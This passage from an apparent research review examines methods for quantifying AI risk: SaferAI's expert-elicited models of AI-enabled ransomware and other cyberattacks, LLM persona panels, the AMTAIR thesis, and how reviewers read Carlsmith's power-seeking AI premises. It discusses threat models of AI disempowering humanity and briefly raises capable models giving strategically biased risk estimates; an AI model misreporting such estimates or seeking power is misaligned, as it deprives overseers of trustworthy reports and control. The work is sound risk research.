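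Even a clear yes might not resolve much of the disagreement between the two groups. On the METR question, one sceptic said that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants thought such a finding would make them less worried, because it would show that the tests were working. Rosenberg and colleagues also warned that people's expectations about AI would affect how they interpreted such events.

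Progress in mathematics has already been faster than most participants expected. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades. But the participants had said that this would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe. If it happened, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics, the same as at the end of the project.

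Participants may have been wrong about what would change their forecasts. Most of the concerned participants said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but several lowered them within weeks because of policy news. Asking the same 22 people again now would test these questions better than their 2023 predictions about themselves did.

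## Expert estimates in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The Forecasting Research Institute used near-term events as clues to a catastrophe decades away. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers studied harms that already happen, mainly cyberattacks, and asked experts how much worse AI would make them. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has done the most detailed work of this kind. In December 2025 it published a general method and nine cyberattack models that use it. Murray and colleagues, who described the method, started with cyberattacks because AI was already adding to the risk and cybersecurity is well suited to measurement.

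Carlsmith's reviewers had to estimate when powerful AI would arrive as well as what it would do. SaferAI instead asked experts what would happen if criminals had an AI that could solve a particular test problem. Disagreement about when such an AI will arrive therefore doesn't affect their estimates.

### Nine scenarios and four quantities

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the SaferAI team defined each scenario by its attacker, its target and the type of attack. It graded attackers on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. With help from four security experts, the team narrowed the possible combinations to nine, favouring common, realistic attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. The scenarios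 range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets.

The second step splits each scenario into four quantities:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success itself depends on a chain of stages. An attempt goes through some of the 14 stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and fails if any of its stages fails. An attacker who has completed one stage must therefore have completed all the earlier ones, so experts estimating the chance of success at each stage only need to assume success at the one before.

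The team had considered drawing a detailed tree of the routes through a typical network, but decided that real networks vary too much and that experts could never supply all the numbers. In the simpler chain, experts have to give one probability for each stage, even though an attacker may go through the same stage several times. The chain also doesn't represent partial success, such as stealing half the data.

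### A baseline without AI

In the third step, the team estimates every quantity for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. Its worked example is a group of about ten criminals who hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. To count such groups, the team began with about 700 affiliates, which are crews that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organizations, and narrowed them down:

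- About a third, which the team rounded to 200, are groups of the right size and skill.
- 40% of those, or 80, attack companies of the right size.
- 40% of those, or 32, both lock the victim's files and threaten to publish them.
- 29% of those, or about 10, get in by the route in the scenario.

Some of these fractions come from industry surveys, but the first is an assumption, and the 700 is based on assumed sizes for eight criminal organizations. The team estimated 1 to 40 groups (5th to 95th percentile) and 200 attempts a year per group, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the two low values gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the two high values gives 20,000, so the baseline is very uncertain even before the model accounts for AI.

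The baseline probabilities for the six stages that experts later reconsidered were 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%. The last is the chance that the victim pays. Their product is 3.3%, so 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year would collect about 65 ransoms a year. Any other stages in the model are at least 85% likely to succeed, so including them would lower both figures somewhat.

A security expert reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. But the reviewers saw finished numbers first, so anchoring may have kept them close to those numbers, as it may have with Carlsmith's reviewers.

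### From test problems to parameters

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI can do. The team looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The team linked each parameter to one of these benchmarks.

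SaferAI had piloted the idea earlier in 2025, when Murray and four co-authors had experts use Cybench and the IDEA protocol to estimate a single parameter. The full ransomware model requires estimates of ten parameters.

For the full model, the team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and gave experts five from each. For each task, experts had to suppose that attackers had an AI that could solve it and everything easier. Real systems are less orderly. The best system on BountyBench that the team knew of had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. To place this system on the scale, the team added up the ranks, which gave 113. It then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the running total stayed below 113:

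1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

The model therefore treats a system that solved five tasks, three of them hard, as one that can solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. An expert who saw which five tasks the system had solved might have given quite different answers.

Neither benchmark tests persuasion. Experts therefore had to infer an AI's skill at negotiating from its skill at hacking to estimate how AI would affect the chance that a victim pays, which many found hard.

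### Nine experts, two rounds

The fifth step is to elicit estimates of how AI changes each parameter. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked only on the ransomware model. AI systems playing the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight models.

Each expert faced 50 questions, covering five tasks for each of ten parameters, and had to give a best guess, a range and reasons for each answer. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds of the IDEA protocol. To reduce the work, the team skipped parameters with a baseline probability of 85% or more, where AI could make little difference.

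The discussion brought out reasons for expecting large and small effects.

| Parameter | Why AI might raise it a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Newcomers could work without joining an established group | The main barriers are reputation and acceptance by other criminals |
| Attempts per attacker | AI speeds up the slowest technical work | More attacks bring a greater risk of getting caught |
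| Chance that the victim pays | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Company policy and professional negotiators matter more |
| Size of the ransom | AI might find more ruthless ways to apply pressure | Attackers already ask for roughly what the victim can afford |
| Cost of recovery | Attackers might reach more systems and more valuable data | In a small company, they can often reach most systems already |

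One ransomware organization had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI hacking skill would not provide. Most of the objections in the right-hand column are likewise about how criminals and their victims behave, so better hacking benchmarks wouldn't settle them.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group mean, by calculating the correlation between the two for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts allowed for the chance that the others were right and at least one hardly did. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, since an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

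Some answers may have been mistakes. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same value for all five tasks, which could be a mistake or a considered view that AI makes no difference to that parameter.

### Combining the answers

For the sixth step, the team turned each answer into a distribution and treated the best guess as its peak, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value. It fitted beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to the probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a related curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean is:

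mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible values, and m is the most likely one.

The curves are needed because multiplying the most likely values gives the wrong result. For example, the beta distribution with shape values 2 and 5 peaks at 0.20, but its mean is 2 / (2 + 5) = 0.29, because it stretches further above the peak than below. If an expert's estimate for each of six stages had this distribution, multiplying the peaks would give a result that is too low by a factor of about 8.5.

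Each simulation run takes all its numbers from one randomly chosen expert, so it doesn't combine different experts' answers as Bates's sampling did. But it draws each parameter separately from that expert's curves, which treats the parameters as independent when they may not be. For example, if an expert is unsure how much AI helps attackers in general, a run can still set its help high at one stage and low at the next. If the same doubt applies to every stage, the model understates both the spread of the totals and their mean. Linking the stages to benchmark tasks should remove some of this shared doubt, but not doubt about how benchmark skill carries over to real attacks.

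### Which parameters moved the total

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected annual damage above the baseline, with the biggest increase in the scenario where amateurs send deceptive emails. An AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised the damage further. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the estimates for the more capable AI are probably the better guide to present systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recommends against basing decisions on the exact figures.

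In the ransomware model, the mean of the simulated totals based on the human experts' estimates was higher than at least three quarters of those totals. Much of the expected damage therefore comes from a minority of very high draws, and a typical run would underestimate it.

The team compared the logarithms of the factors by which the four quantities increased to see which contributed most to the change. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the probability of success by 2 and damage by 1.1. The total rises by a factor of 3.96, and the shares are 29%, 13%, 50% and 7%, respectively. In the nine models, the largest contributor varied by scenario but was never the number of attempts.

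The experts on the ransomware model disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. AI can raise an 80% chance of success by a factor of 1.25 at most, and even certain success at all six stages would multiply the 3.3% overall chance of success by only about 30. The number of attackers has no comparable limit.

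In all nine scenarios, the four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, and learning the value of any one would have left much of that uncertainty. Splitting the risk into steps therefore gave little guidance about where research would most reduce the uncertainty, although Murray and colleagues had argued that it would provide such guidance.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. These estimates came from AI systems, whose stated rationale was that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, which can lower a mean by itself. For example, if the baseline number of attackers lies between 1 and 40 and is most likely 10, the PERT mean is 13.5. If the estimate with AI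 runs from 8 to 14 and is most likely 11, the mean is 11, so the calculated risk falls even though the best guess has risen. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

### A network for setting thresholds

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using a Bayesian network to judge whether an AI has crossed a safety threshold. The final node would give probabilities for states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and these probabilities would change as new evidence came in. In their example, an AI crosses the threshold if its abilities change attackers' methods too quickly for defenders to keep up, or if it rapidly transforms the threat in some other way.

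They illustrate one part of this with a small network about phishing, tricking people with messages that appear to come from someone they trust. Some nodes describe the attacker's advantages, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe defences, such as email filters. Together, the nodes determine the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. A company could use such a network to estimate how much improving its filters would offset better-written messages. SaferAI's models can't do this because they leave out how defenders respond to AI. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards.

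The network can combine an expert's judgment with data by treating the judgment as a set of imaginary observations, with more of them for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of employees would open a certain message, and the analysts count this as 20 observations. If 40 of 80 employees open the message in a trial, the combined estimate is:

(0.30 × 20 + 40) / (20 + 80) = 0.46

The answer depends on the weight of 20, and an expert's own confidence may be a poor basis for choosing that weight. SaferAI's experts varied widely in whether they were less confident when they disagreed with the rest of the group.

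The proposal offers a plan and an illustration but no elicited probabilities. Jackson and colleagues list evidence that could inform the nodes. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in personalized messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Messages by human experts did about as well as the AI system's. In a 2022 model by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, AI matched human experts, at a rate of 30%, only under the most optimistic assumptions about AI's abilities. Experiments can therefore quickly make a modeler's guesses out of date. But Jackson and colleagues found no standard way to turn test results into probabilities for a node. SaferAI used experts for this step, so the Berkeley network would probably need a similar elicitation.

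### What 22 experts left open

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues, including people from both projects, published a report on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants couldn't settle how to structure a model of a contest in which attackers and defenders both adapt. Most models cover one attack on one fixed set of defences, but each side changes its methods during an attack and from month to month. Modelling these changes would require many more parameters. Frequently rebuilding simple models would avoid that, but participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

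They did largely agree that the field needs several models of the same risk. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but rank three defences in the same order, which could be enough for a company that has to choose one. Setting a threshold is harder. A regulator who wants assurance that an AI is safe needs an upper bound, but any set of scenarios leaves out some attacks, so its total is best read as a lower bound. Nobody had a test for when a set of scenarios covers enough of the risk, or an agreed way to combine models that give different results.

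The participants thought that good estimates require people who know both AI and the field under attack, and such people are scarce. Jackson and colleagues add that researchers rely on experts partly because existing tests are poor. A benchmark shows whether an AI can do a task under controlled conditions, but an expert has to estimate how that result would carry over to a real attack. Better interviews won't help much if the experts have no relevant data on which to base their estimates.

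Validation was the least developed area. The participants suggested varying each input to see how much the total changes, and checking whether the most important inputs keep the same ranking when different people supply the numbers. Neither check requires a record of catastrophes, but a model could pass both and still be wrong. A stronger check is to test one part of the model. For example, researchers could measure how much more successful novices are with an AI than without one, then compare the difference with the experts' estimate for that part. This could work for amateur attackers, but researchers can't run such a trial with a state's best intelligence operatives.

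### What damage data could test

SaferAI estimates harms that happen every year, so records of damage could eventually contradict its estimates. For example, Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures showed no rise, that would be a clear reason to review the model. Smaller effects are much harder to detect.

Other causes can hide AI's effect on ransomware payments. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency and one of SaferAI's sources, reported that ransom payments passed $1 billion in 2023 and fell by about 36% in 2024, when police disrupted LockBit, which had been one of the biggest ransomware groups. If AI had raised payments by 50% in a year when other causes cut them by 36%, the total would have fallen by 4%, and AI would have seemed to have no effect.

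Definitions can make an even bigger difference. One source in SaferAI's baseline counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. SaferAI calculated that this would mean about 160,000 attempts a year for each of 3,000 criminals, while its own baseline has a group of ten making 200 attempts. The larger count probably includes every automated scan or email. A modeler has to check that any such series counts the same events as the model before using it as a test.

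Damage records also rarely show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect AI's contribution to become harder to identify as attackers use AI routinely, because there will be few attacks without AI to compare with. SaferAI's estimates assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of the AI, so if damage stayed flat, the experts might have overestimated AI's effect, or attackers might have been slow to adopt AI. A fair test would need a prediction made in advance, with a fixed definition of damage and a separate estimate of how many attackers use AI.

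### From ransomware to catastrophe

In the most destructive of the nine scenarios, a state carries out an attack that cuts power to about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses. Those losses would exceed the $1 billion that California's 2025 law on advanced AI treats as catastrophic, but the scenario is far below the threshold of $100 billion or a million deaths in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The nine human experts did not estimate this scenario.

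The method would also estimate damage less well for larger disasters. Experts give a best guess and a range, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that experts find it hard to allow for rare extremes. If one successful attack in a thousand does 10,000 times the usual damage, the average damage is about 11 times the usual amount, so an expert who pictures a normal attack would miss most of the average.

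Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. For biological weapons, they cite other researchers' estimates of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make dangerous pathogens. They note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk so far.

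Neither the nine SaferAI models nor the Berkeley network covers loss of control. The four quantities can't easily be applied to it, because "number of attackers" has no obvious meaning when the danger comes from the AI itself. The baseline without AI is also zero, so experts can't express AI's effect as a multiple of it. The SaferAI team had the same difficulty with cyberattacks that nobody yet attempts.

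The method's more general formula would still work for loss of control. It multiplies the frequency of a triggering event, the probability that the rest of the sequence follows, and the resulting harm. But someone would have to choose the triggering event and the steps that follow it. The workshop report points out that loss of control has no historical precedents and no shared catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, so a team would have to write the steps itself, as Carlsmith did, and some experts would probably reject them.

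## Language models as model builders and estimators

The nine human experts on SaferAI's ransomware model had to commit weeks or months to it, and it was only one of nine risk models. Some researchers have therefore begun to use language models to extract a risk model's structure from a written argument, which the MTAIR team did by hand, and to supply numbers for the nodes in place of human experts.

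### From a text to a network

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, presents a system for drawing the structure. Its name is AMTAIR, for Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates that turning a single argument into a formal model by hand, as MTAIR did, takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. AMTAIR is meant to do it in minutes:

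1. A language model (Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude) reads the text and lists its variables and their possible states.
2. It works out which variables influence which, and writes an outline with each cause indented beneath its effect.
3. A program turns the outline into questions, one for each probability that a Bayesian network of that shape requires.
4. The language model answers them, using the author's own numbers where the text has any and converting words such as "likely" where it doesn't.
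5. The program builds the network and displays it. A user can then change a probability to represent a policy and recalculate the risk.

People can check the outline before any numbers go in, but the numbers need checking too, as Meyer's simplest example shows. The input is three sentences about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, one of which says that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The output in the chapter *AMTAIR* gives the sprinkler a 1% chance of running in the rain and a 40% chance otherwise. The input contains no numbers, and nearly all the output matches the figures that reference works print for this standard teaching example, so the numbers probably came from those figures.

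The output also puts the overall probability at 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass. But with a 20% chance of rain, the sprinkler's probability should be:

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322

The two figures seem to have been swapped. Meyer calls the probabilities coherent because each set adds up to 1, but that test can't detect this mistake.

### Carlsmith's argument with 23 nodes

Meyer's main example is Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. AMTAIR turned the report's six premises and the reasoning around them into 23 nodes joined by 29 arrows, which required more than 100 probabilities. Carlsmith had given one for each premise, so the language model had to infer most of the rest.

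One node, for example, represents whether developers deploy a system that may be misaligned. If the incentives to build such systems are strong, the probability is 0.90 when the AI is deceptive and 0.75 when it isn't. If the incentives are weak, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30. These are reasonable guesses, but Carlsmith's premises contain no such numbers, and the printed table doesn't distinguish his estimates from the language model's.

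The probabilities at the end of the network are inconsistent. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. That implies a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the network lists 5%, which is Carlsmith's published total. The 0.208 equals the product of his first three premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40), so the network seems to omit his numbers for high-impact failures and disempowerment.

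The error matters for policy analysis. Meyer considers a law that requires safety certification before deployment, and assumes it would cut the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The estimated risk of catastrophe then falls from 5% to about 1.2%. If the risk starts at 20%, the same proportional cut leaves nearly 5%. In both cases, the size of the reduction depends mostly on the assumption that certification is 80% to 90% effective, which no text by Carlsmith supports.

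### How accurate the extraction is

A system like this is hard to score because competent readers map the same text differently. Meyer gives the example of a short passage about advanced AI that pursues self-preservation and resources. One reader might draw a single chain from advanced AI to catastrophe, while another might draw self-preservation, resource-seeking and failed alignment as three separate causes.

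An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, nevertheless reports that AMTAIR's structures had an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 for well-structured arguments. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system extracted. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.75 means that a quarter of the extracted items are wrong and a quarter of the correct items are missing. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

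AMTAIR's probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. That is a loose standard for a chain of premises. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by 0.15 would reduce his total from 5% to 0.8%. Raising them all by 0.15, with the last capped at 1, would increase it to 18%.

Even these figures are uncertain. The appendix doesn't report how many texts they come from, and in the main chapter Meyer describes comprehensive validation as future work and predicts what it "would likely" find.

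The comparison between two human readers is more informative. Johannes and Jelena Meyer independently mapped the causal links in a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. About 85% of their main links overlapped, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* reports that their estimates differed by 20 to 30 percentage points where they tried to quantify the links. The paper contains few numbers. It says, for instance, that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare, which Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could turn into any probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

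Each reader needed four to six hours, and Meyer puts AMTAIR's time at under two minutes. But extra speed doesn't help recover a probability that the text doesn't give.

Meyer gives an example of another weakness in the chapter *Discussion*. Given a sentence arguing that alignment may be possible but that economic incentives could defeat it, AMTAIR might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives but miss the connection between them, which is the point of the sentence. He also suspects that language models give too much weight to whatever comes early in a document and to claims by people with impressive credentials. He proposes adversarial tests for such faults but reports no results. He recommends using AMTAIR with expert oversight and advises caution about using it on politically contentious texts or without human review.

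### Five personas and nine experts

SaferAI used language models to estimate numbers. Before relying on the language models, Murray and colleagues wanted to compare them with human experts, and they could do this using the nine experts' answers on the ransomware model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five personas on the simulated panel, each based on a written description of a cybersecurity expert with particular skills. For each question, the model received the baseline value, broke the benchmark task into steps and judged their difficulty. It then made an initial estimate, considered what its range implied, and gave a final answer. The team tried a second round in which the personas' answers were combined, but it made little difference, so they used only one round.

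In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a language model's estimates were closer to those of human experts for probabilities than for quantities. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. The experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times the increase implied by the language model's.

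The gap can be this large because the quantities multiply. If one panel's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another panel's, its total is one-eighth of the other's.

The close agreement on probabilities is also less impressive because both panels saw the same baselines, and a high baseline leaves little room for a probability to rise. Even two people guessing would give fairly similar estimates for some stages.

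The personas also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and were less consistent about giving wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. Sometimes they expected an AI to help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could solve all the easier ones too. That looks like a mistake, but the team suggests that the language model's judgment of the tasks' difficulty might have been more accurate than the ranking. The human experts also saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

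Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The SaferAI team thinks the language model may systematically underestimate total risk. That bias would also affect the other eight models, because the language model's personas supplied their estimates. One cybersecurity expert checked those estimates for implausible values, but an expert reviewing one number at a time could easily miss a modest bias shared by all of them.

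A later paper, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), tested panels of language models on three cybersecurity benchmarks with known answers. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the benchmark results and improved as the researchers supplied more evidence. This is the best evidence so far that such panels can track real quantities. But correlation doesn't detect a constant bias. A panel whose every estimate was half the true value would still have a correlation of 1, and SaferAI was worried about underestimation in particular. Benchmark results also can't show whether a panel is right about how many people would take up ransomware if AI made it easier.

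### Whether a larger panel helps

The main argument for using language models is that they cost less than human experts. A team can get thousands of estimates for many scenarios and repeat the exercise when a better AI comes out. It can also have each simulated expert answer every question in a large risk model, which human panels rarely have time to do.

More answers don't necessarily contain much more information, though. Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes, and five personas played by one language model probably share many of theirs. If the errors of n equally accurate estimators have a correlation of r with each other, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent estimators:

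n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are equivalent to 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for SaferAI's personas, but their narrow spread is a reason to suspect it is high. Using language models from several companies might help, though these models are trained on much of the same text.

A language model may also repeat published estimates. One asked about Carlsmith's premises was probably trained on his report, many of the reviews and online arguments about them. If it answers 5%, it may be repeating Carlsmith's estimate, and treating that answer as another expert's would count his estimate twice. SaferAI's comparison mostly avoids this problem because the team hadn't yet published the human estimates. They are public now, so anyone repeating the test with a newer language model would need new questions.

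Jackson and colleagues report that some participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modeling were concerned about replacing human experts with such a new and little-tested method, but that there was also a strong desire to find out whether it works, because human experts are scarce.

Jackson and colleagues also discuss research on using language models to produce prior distributions, which express what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data. In the Berkeley phishing network, for example, a language model would supply the imaginary observations instead of an expert. Capstick and colleagues built AutoElicit, which produces priors for statistical prediction, and human experts can improve these priors by describing what they know in ordinary language. The team tested AutoElicit on tasks such as clinical classification, which are much better defined than a node like "AI systems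 evade human control."

Selby and colleagues found that language models can produce informative priors and that expert personas improve the results. But the priors were biased towards subjects well covered in the training data, and different models gave inconsistent answers. Both problems are a concern for estimates of AI catastrophe, because the published record is mostly argument and comes largely from people already interested in the risk.

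Asking a language model to estimate AI risk is also somewhat circular, because a model that underestimates what AI can do will tend to underestimate the risk too. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable systems might give strategically biased answers if they recognize what the estimates are for. Even if the estimates were good, policymakers might trust them less than a human panel's. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining language models with human oversight, which is reasonable, but the humans need to make some estimates of their own first so that they don't anchor on the model's.

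Current language models may no longer have some of the faults described here, since they are much more capable than GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models should miss fewer links in a text and make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But the probabilities they give for a catastrophe would be just as hard to check.

### What the output measures

A simulated panel is a poor substitute for human experts for learning why experts disagree. The spread among SaferAI's personas shows how much one language model's answers vary when it plays different cybersecurity experts. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and a panel that agrees too readily could make those quantities look settled. A persona can also draw only on reasons that somebody has written down, and it has little chance to learn how people weigh them. Carlsmith suspected that this weighing was behind much of the disagreement.

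If an author gave no probability, a number extracted from the text partly measures how the reader interprets words like "may". The numbers that Baum and colleagues assigned to Bostrom and Goertzel have the same problem. Two networks drawn from two experts' papers could therefore differ at a node because the experts disagree, because one writes more cautiously, or because the language model interpreted the papers differently.

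Repeating the extraction can help to separate these explanations. Meyer notes in the prompt written for AMTAIR that several extractions from one text tend to agree where the author is clear and diverge where the text is ambiguous. If ten extractions from the same paper give a node values from 0.2 to 0.7, a difference of 0.3 between that paper and another is weak evidence that their authors disagree. Someone planning an elicitation could also test each draft question by giving a language model several slightly different wordings of it. If the answers vary a lot, the question probably needs a more precise definition before it goes to human experts.

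AMTAIR's structures may be more useful than its probabilities. AMTAIR draws a new structure for each text, so a network based on Goertzel's 2015 review could include his doubt that an AI without human values would wipe people out. The fault tree that Baum and colleagues used had no node for that doubt. The network might be wrong, but Goertzel could correct a draft much faster than he could build one, and he could then supply the probabilities himself or refuse to.

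## How experts read the same variables differently

A probability is only informative if it is clear which event it refers to. In most of these exercises, some experts probably gave numbers for events other than the ones the modelers had in mind. Experts differed over which AI systems count as advanced, what counts as a catastrophe, what to assume, and whether humans losing power would be bad. Nobody has measured how much of the spread in the answers came from these differences in interpretation, but in some cases the records allow a rough estimate.

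### Which AI systems count

The MTAIR team worried that experts would mean different things by "HLMI" and "mesa-optimizer", so it worked on terms before asking for numbers. Carlsmith's reviewers had a long report that defined its terms, but Thorstad and Lifland still wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and Thorstad also wanted one of agentic planning.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith meant different things by "planning". In the form he returned to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel defined it as improving a system's behaviour by running simulations, without new experience of the real world. He couldn't see how a feedforward network with frozen weights could do this. (Such a network passes each input through its layers once and doesn't learn while in use.) Carlsmith replied that the network could still simulate the results of several actions and choose between them, and that he would call this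 planning.

They continued the discussion in the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, using the Go program AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo normally simulates sequences of moves before it plays, and it plays better when it has longer to search. Without the search, its network just outputs a move. Garfinkel thought only the version with the search clearly plans. Carlsmith's definition requires only that something like a simulation helps determine the output, which could in principle happen inside the network.

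The ambiguity about planning matters because Garfinkel and Carlsmith had different reasons for thinking that planning is dangerous. Garfinkel mainly thought it could hide harmful strategies from developers. Carlsmith thought that a system that models the world to achieve objectives can notice that power would help. After Carlsmith's replies, Garfinkel thought they still hadn't understood each other. The ambiguity matters less now because language models often give better answers when they have longer to reason, which fits even Garfinkel's stricter idea of planning.

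The word "system" was also ambiguous. Carlsmith's report discusses AI that could automate tasks such as engineering, but Garfinkel pointed out that engineering on the scale of the International Space Station takes thousands of people. The AI equivalent might be thousands of separate models. Garfinkel was more optimistic about a world where power-seeking arises only from interactions among many models. Two reviewers could therefore give different answers on alignment difficulty because one imagined a single network and the other imagined many models working together like a company.

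One superforecaster found the term "strategic awareness" unclear and answered every question twice, under two different definitions. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reported the average of the two sets of answers, which doesn't represent this person's view under either definition. The averaged total was 0.1%, so neither definition can have given much more than 0.2%, which limits how much the choice of definition can have mattered to the total.

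The superforecasters' group forecasts also depended heavily on which term was used. They gave an 80% chance that building APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 40% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but AGI will not exist. This is possible because an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, and because building one could be feasible before anyone does it. Carlsmith accepted that the two forecasts are compatible but left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

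In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the gap was even larger. Superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. Superforecaster estimates for powerful AI by 2070 therefore include 13%, 40% and 80%. The groups and dates differ, but the definitions probably account for much of the range.

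### What has to go wrong

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Garfinkel called this the central thing the report was trying to predict, but said he was still unsure which outcomes qualify. Killing everyone obviously qualifies, as does an AI government that imprisons or persecutes people. Carlsmith also included outcomes where humans aren't persecuted but lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their own ends, especially beyond Earth. A reviewer who pictured only the violent cases would have left these out.

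Garfinkel illustrated the problem with the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds, called ems, run the economy. He supposed that AI developers had made the ems by training systems to imitate people very closely, and asked whether humanity had been disempowered. He could see a case for either answer.

Even a reviewer who asked Carlsmith would not have got a clear yes or no. He replied that the answer depends on whether the ems are human, and he tends to think that literal copies of human minds are. If they aren't, it depends on how far people intended the change. The ems might, for example, gain power through a long series of voluntary trades whose result most people would have rejected if they had thought about it. Carlsmith called this an edge case under his own definition and said such cases could well matter in practice.

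Aschenbrenner seems to have read the same premise more narrowly. Much of the review he sent to Open Philanthropy is about whether a single AI could take over the world. Carlsmith answered that his main concern doesn't require one AI to take over. He imagined a world of powerful AI systems that each maximize clicks on a different website. They compete and keep each other in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them.

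That difference in reading explains only part of Aschenbrenner's 20% on disempowerment. He also considered many AIs failing together and thought it unlikely. Carlsmith expected much of their disagreement to be about the world, specifically whether people would stay competitive using the tools they can control.

Other exercises avoided the word "disempowerment" and chose outcomes that are easier to recognize, but they didn't choose the same ones.

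| Exercise | What has to happen | By |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | AI that seeks power in unintended ways permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and this is an existential catastrophe | 2070 |
| Good Judgment's extra question | Loss of control of AGI ends humanity or drastically curtails its future, assuming AGI exists by 2070 | 2200 |
| Conditional trees | AI causes human extinction, with fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 |
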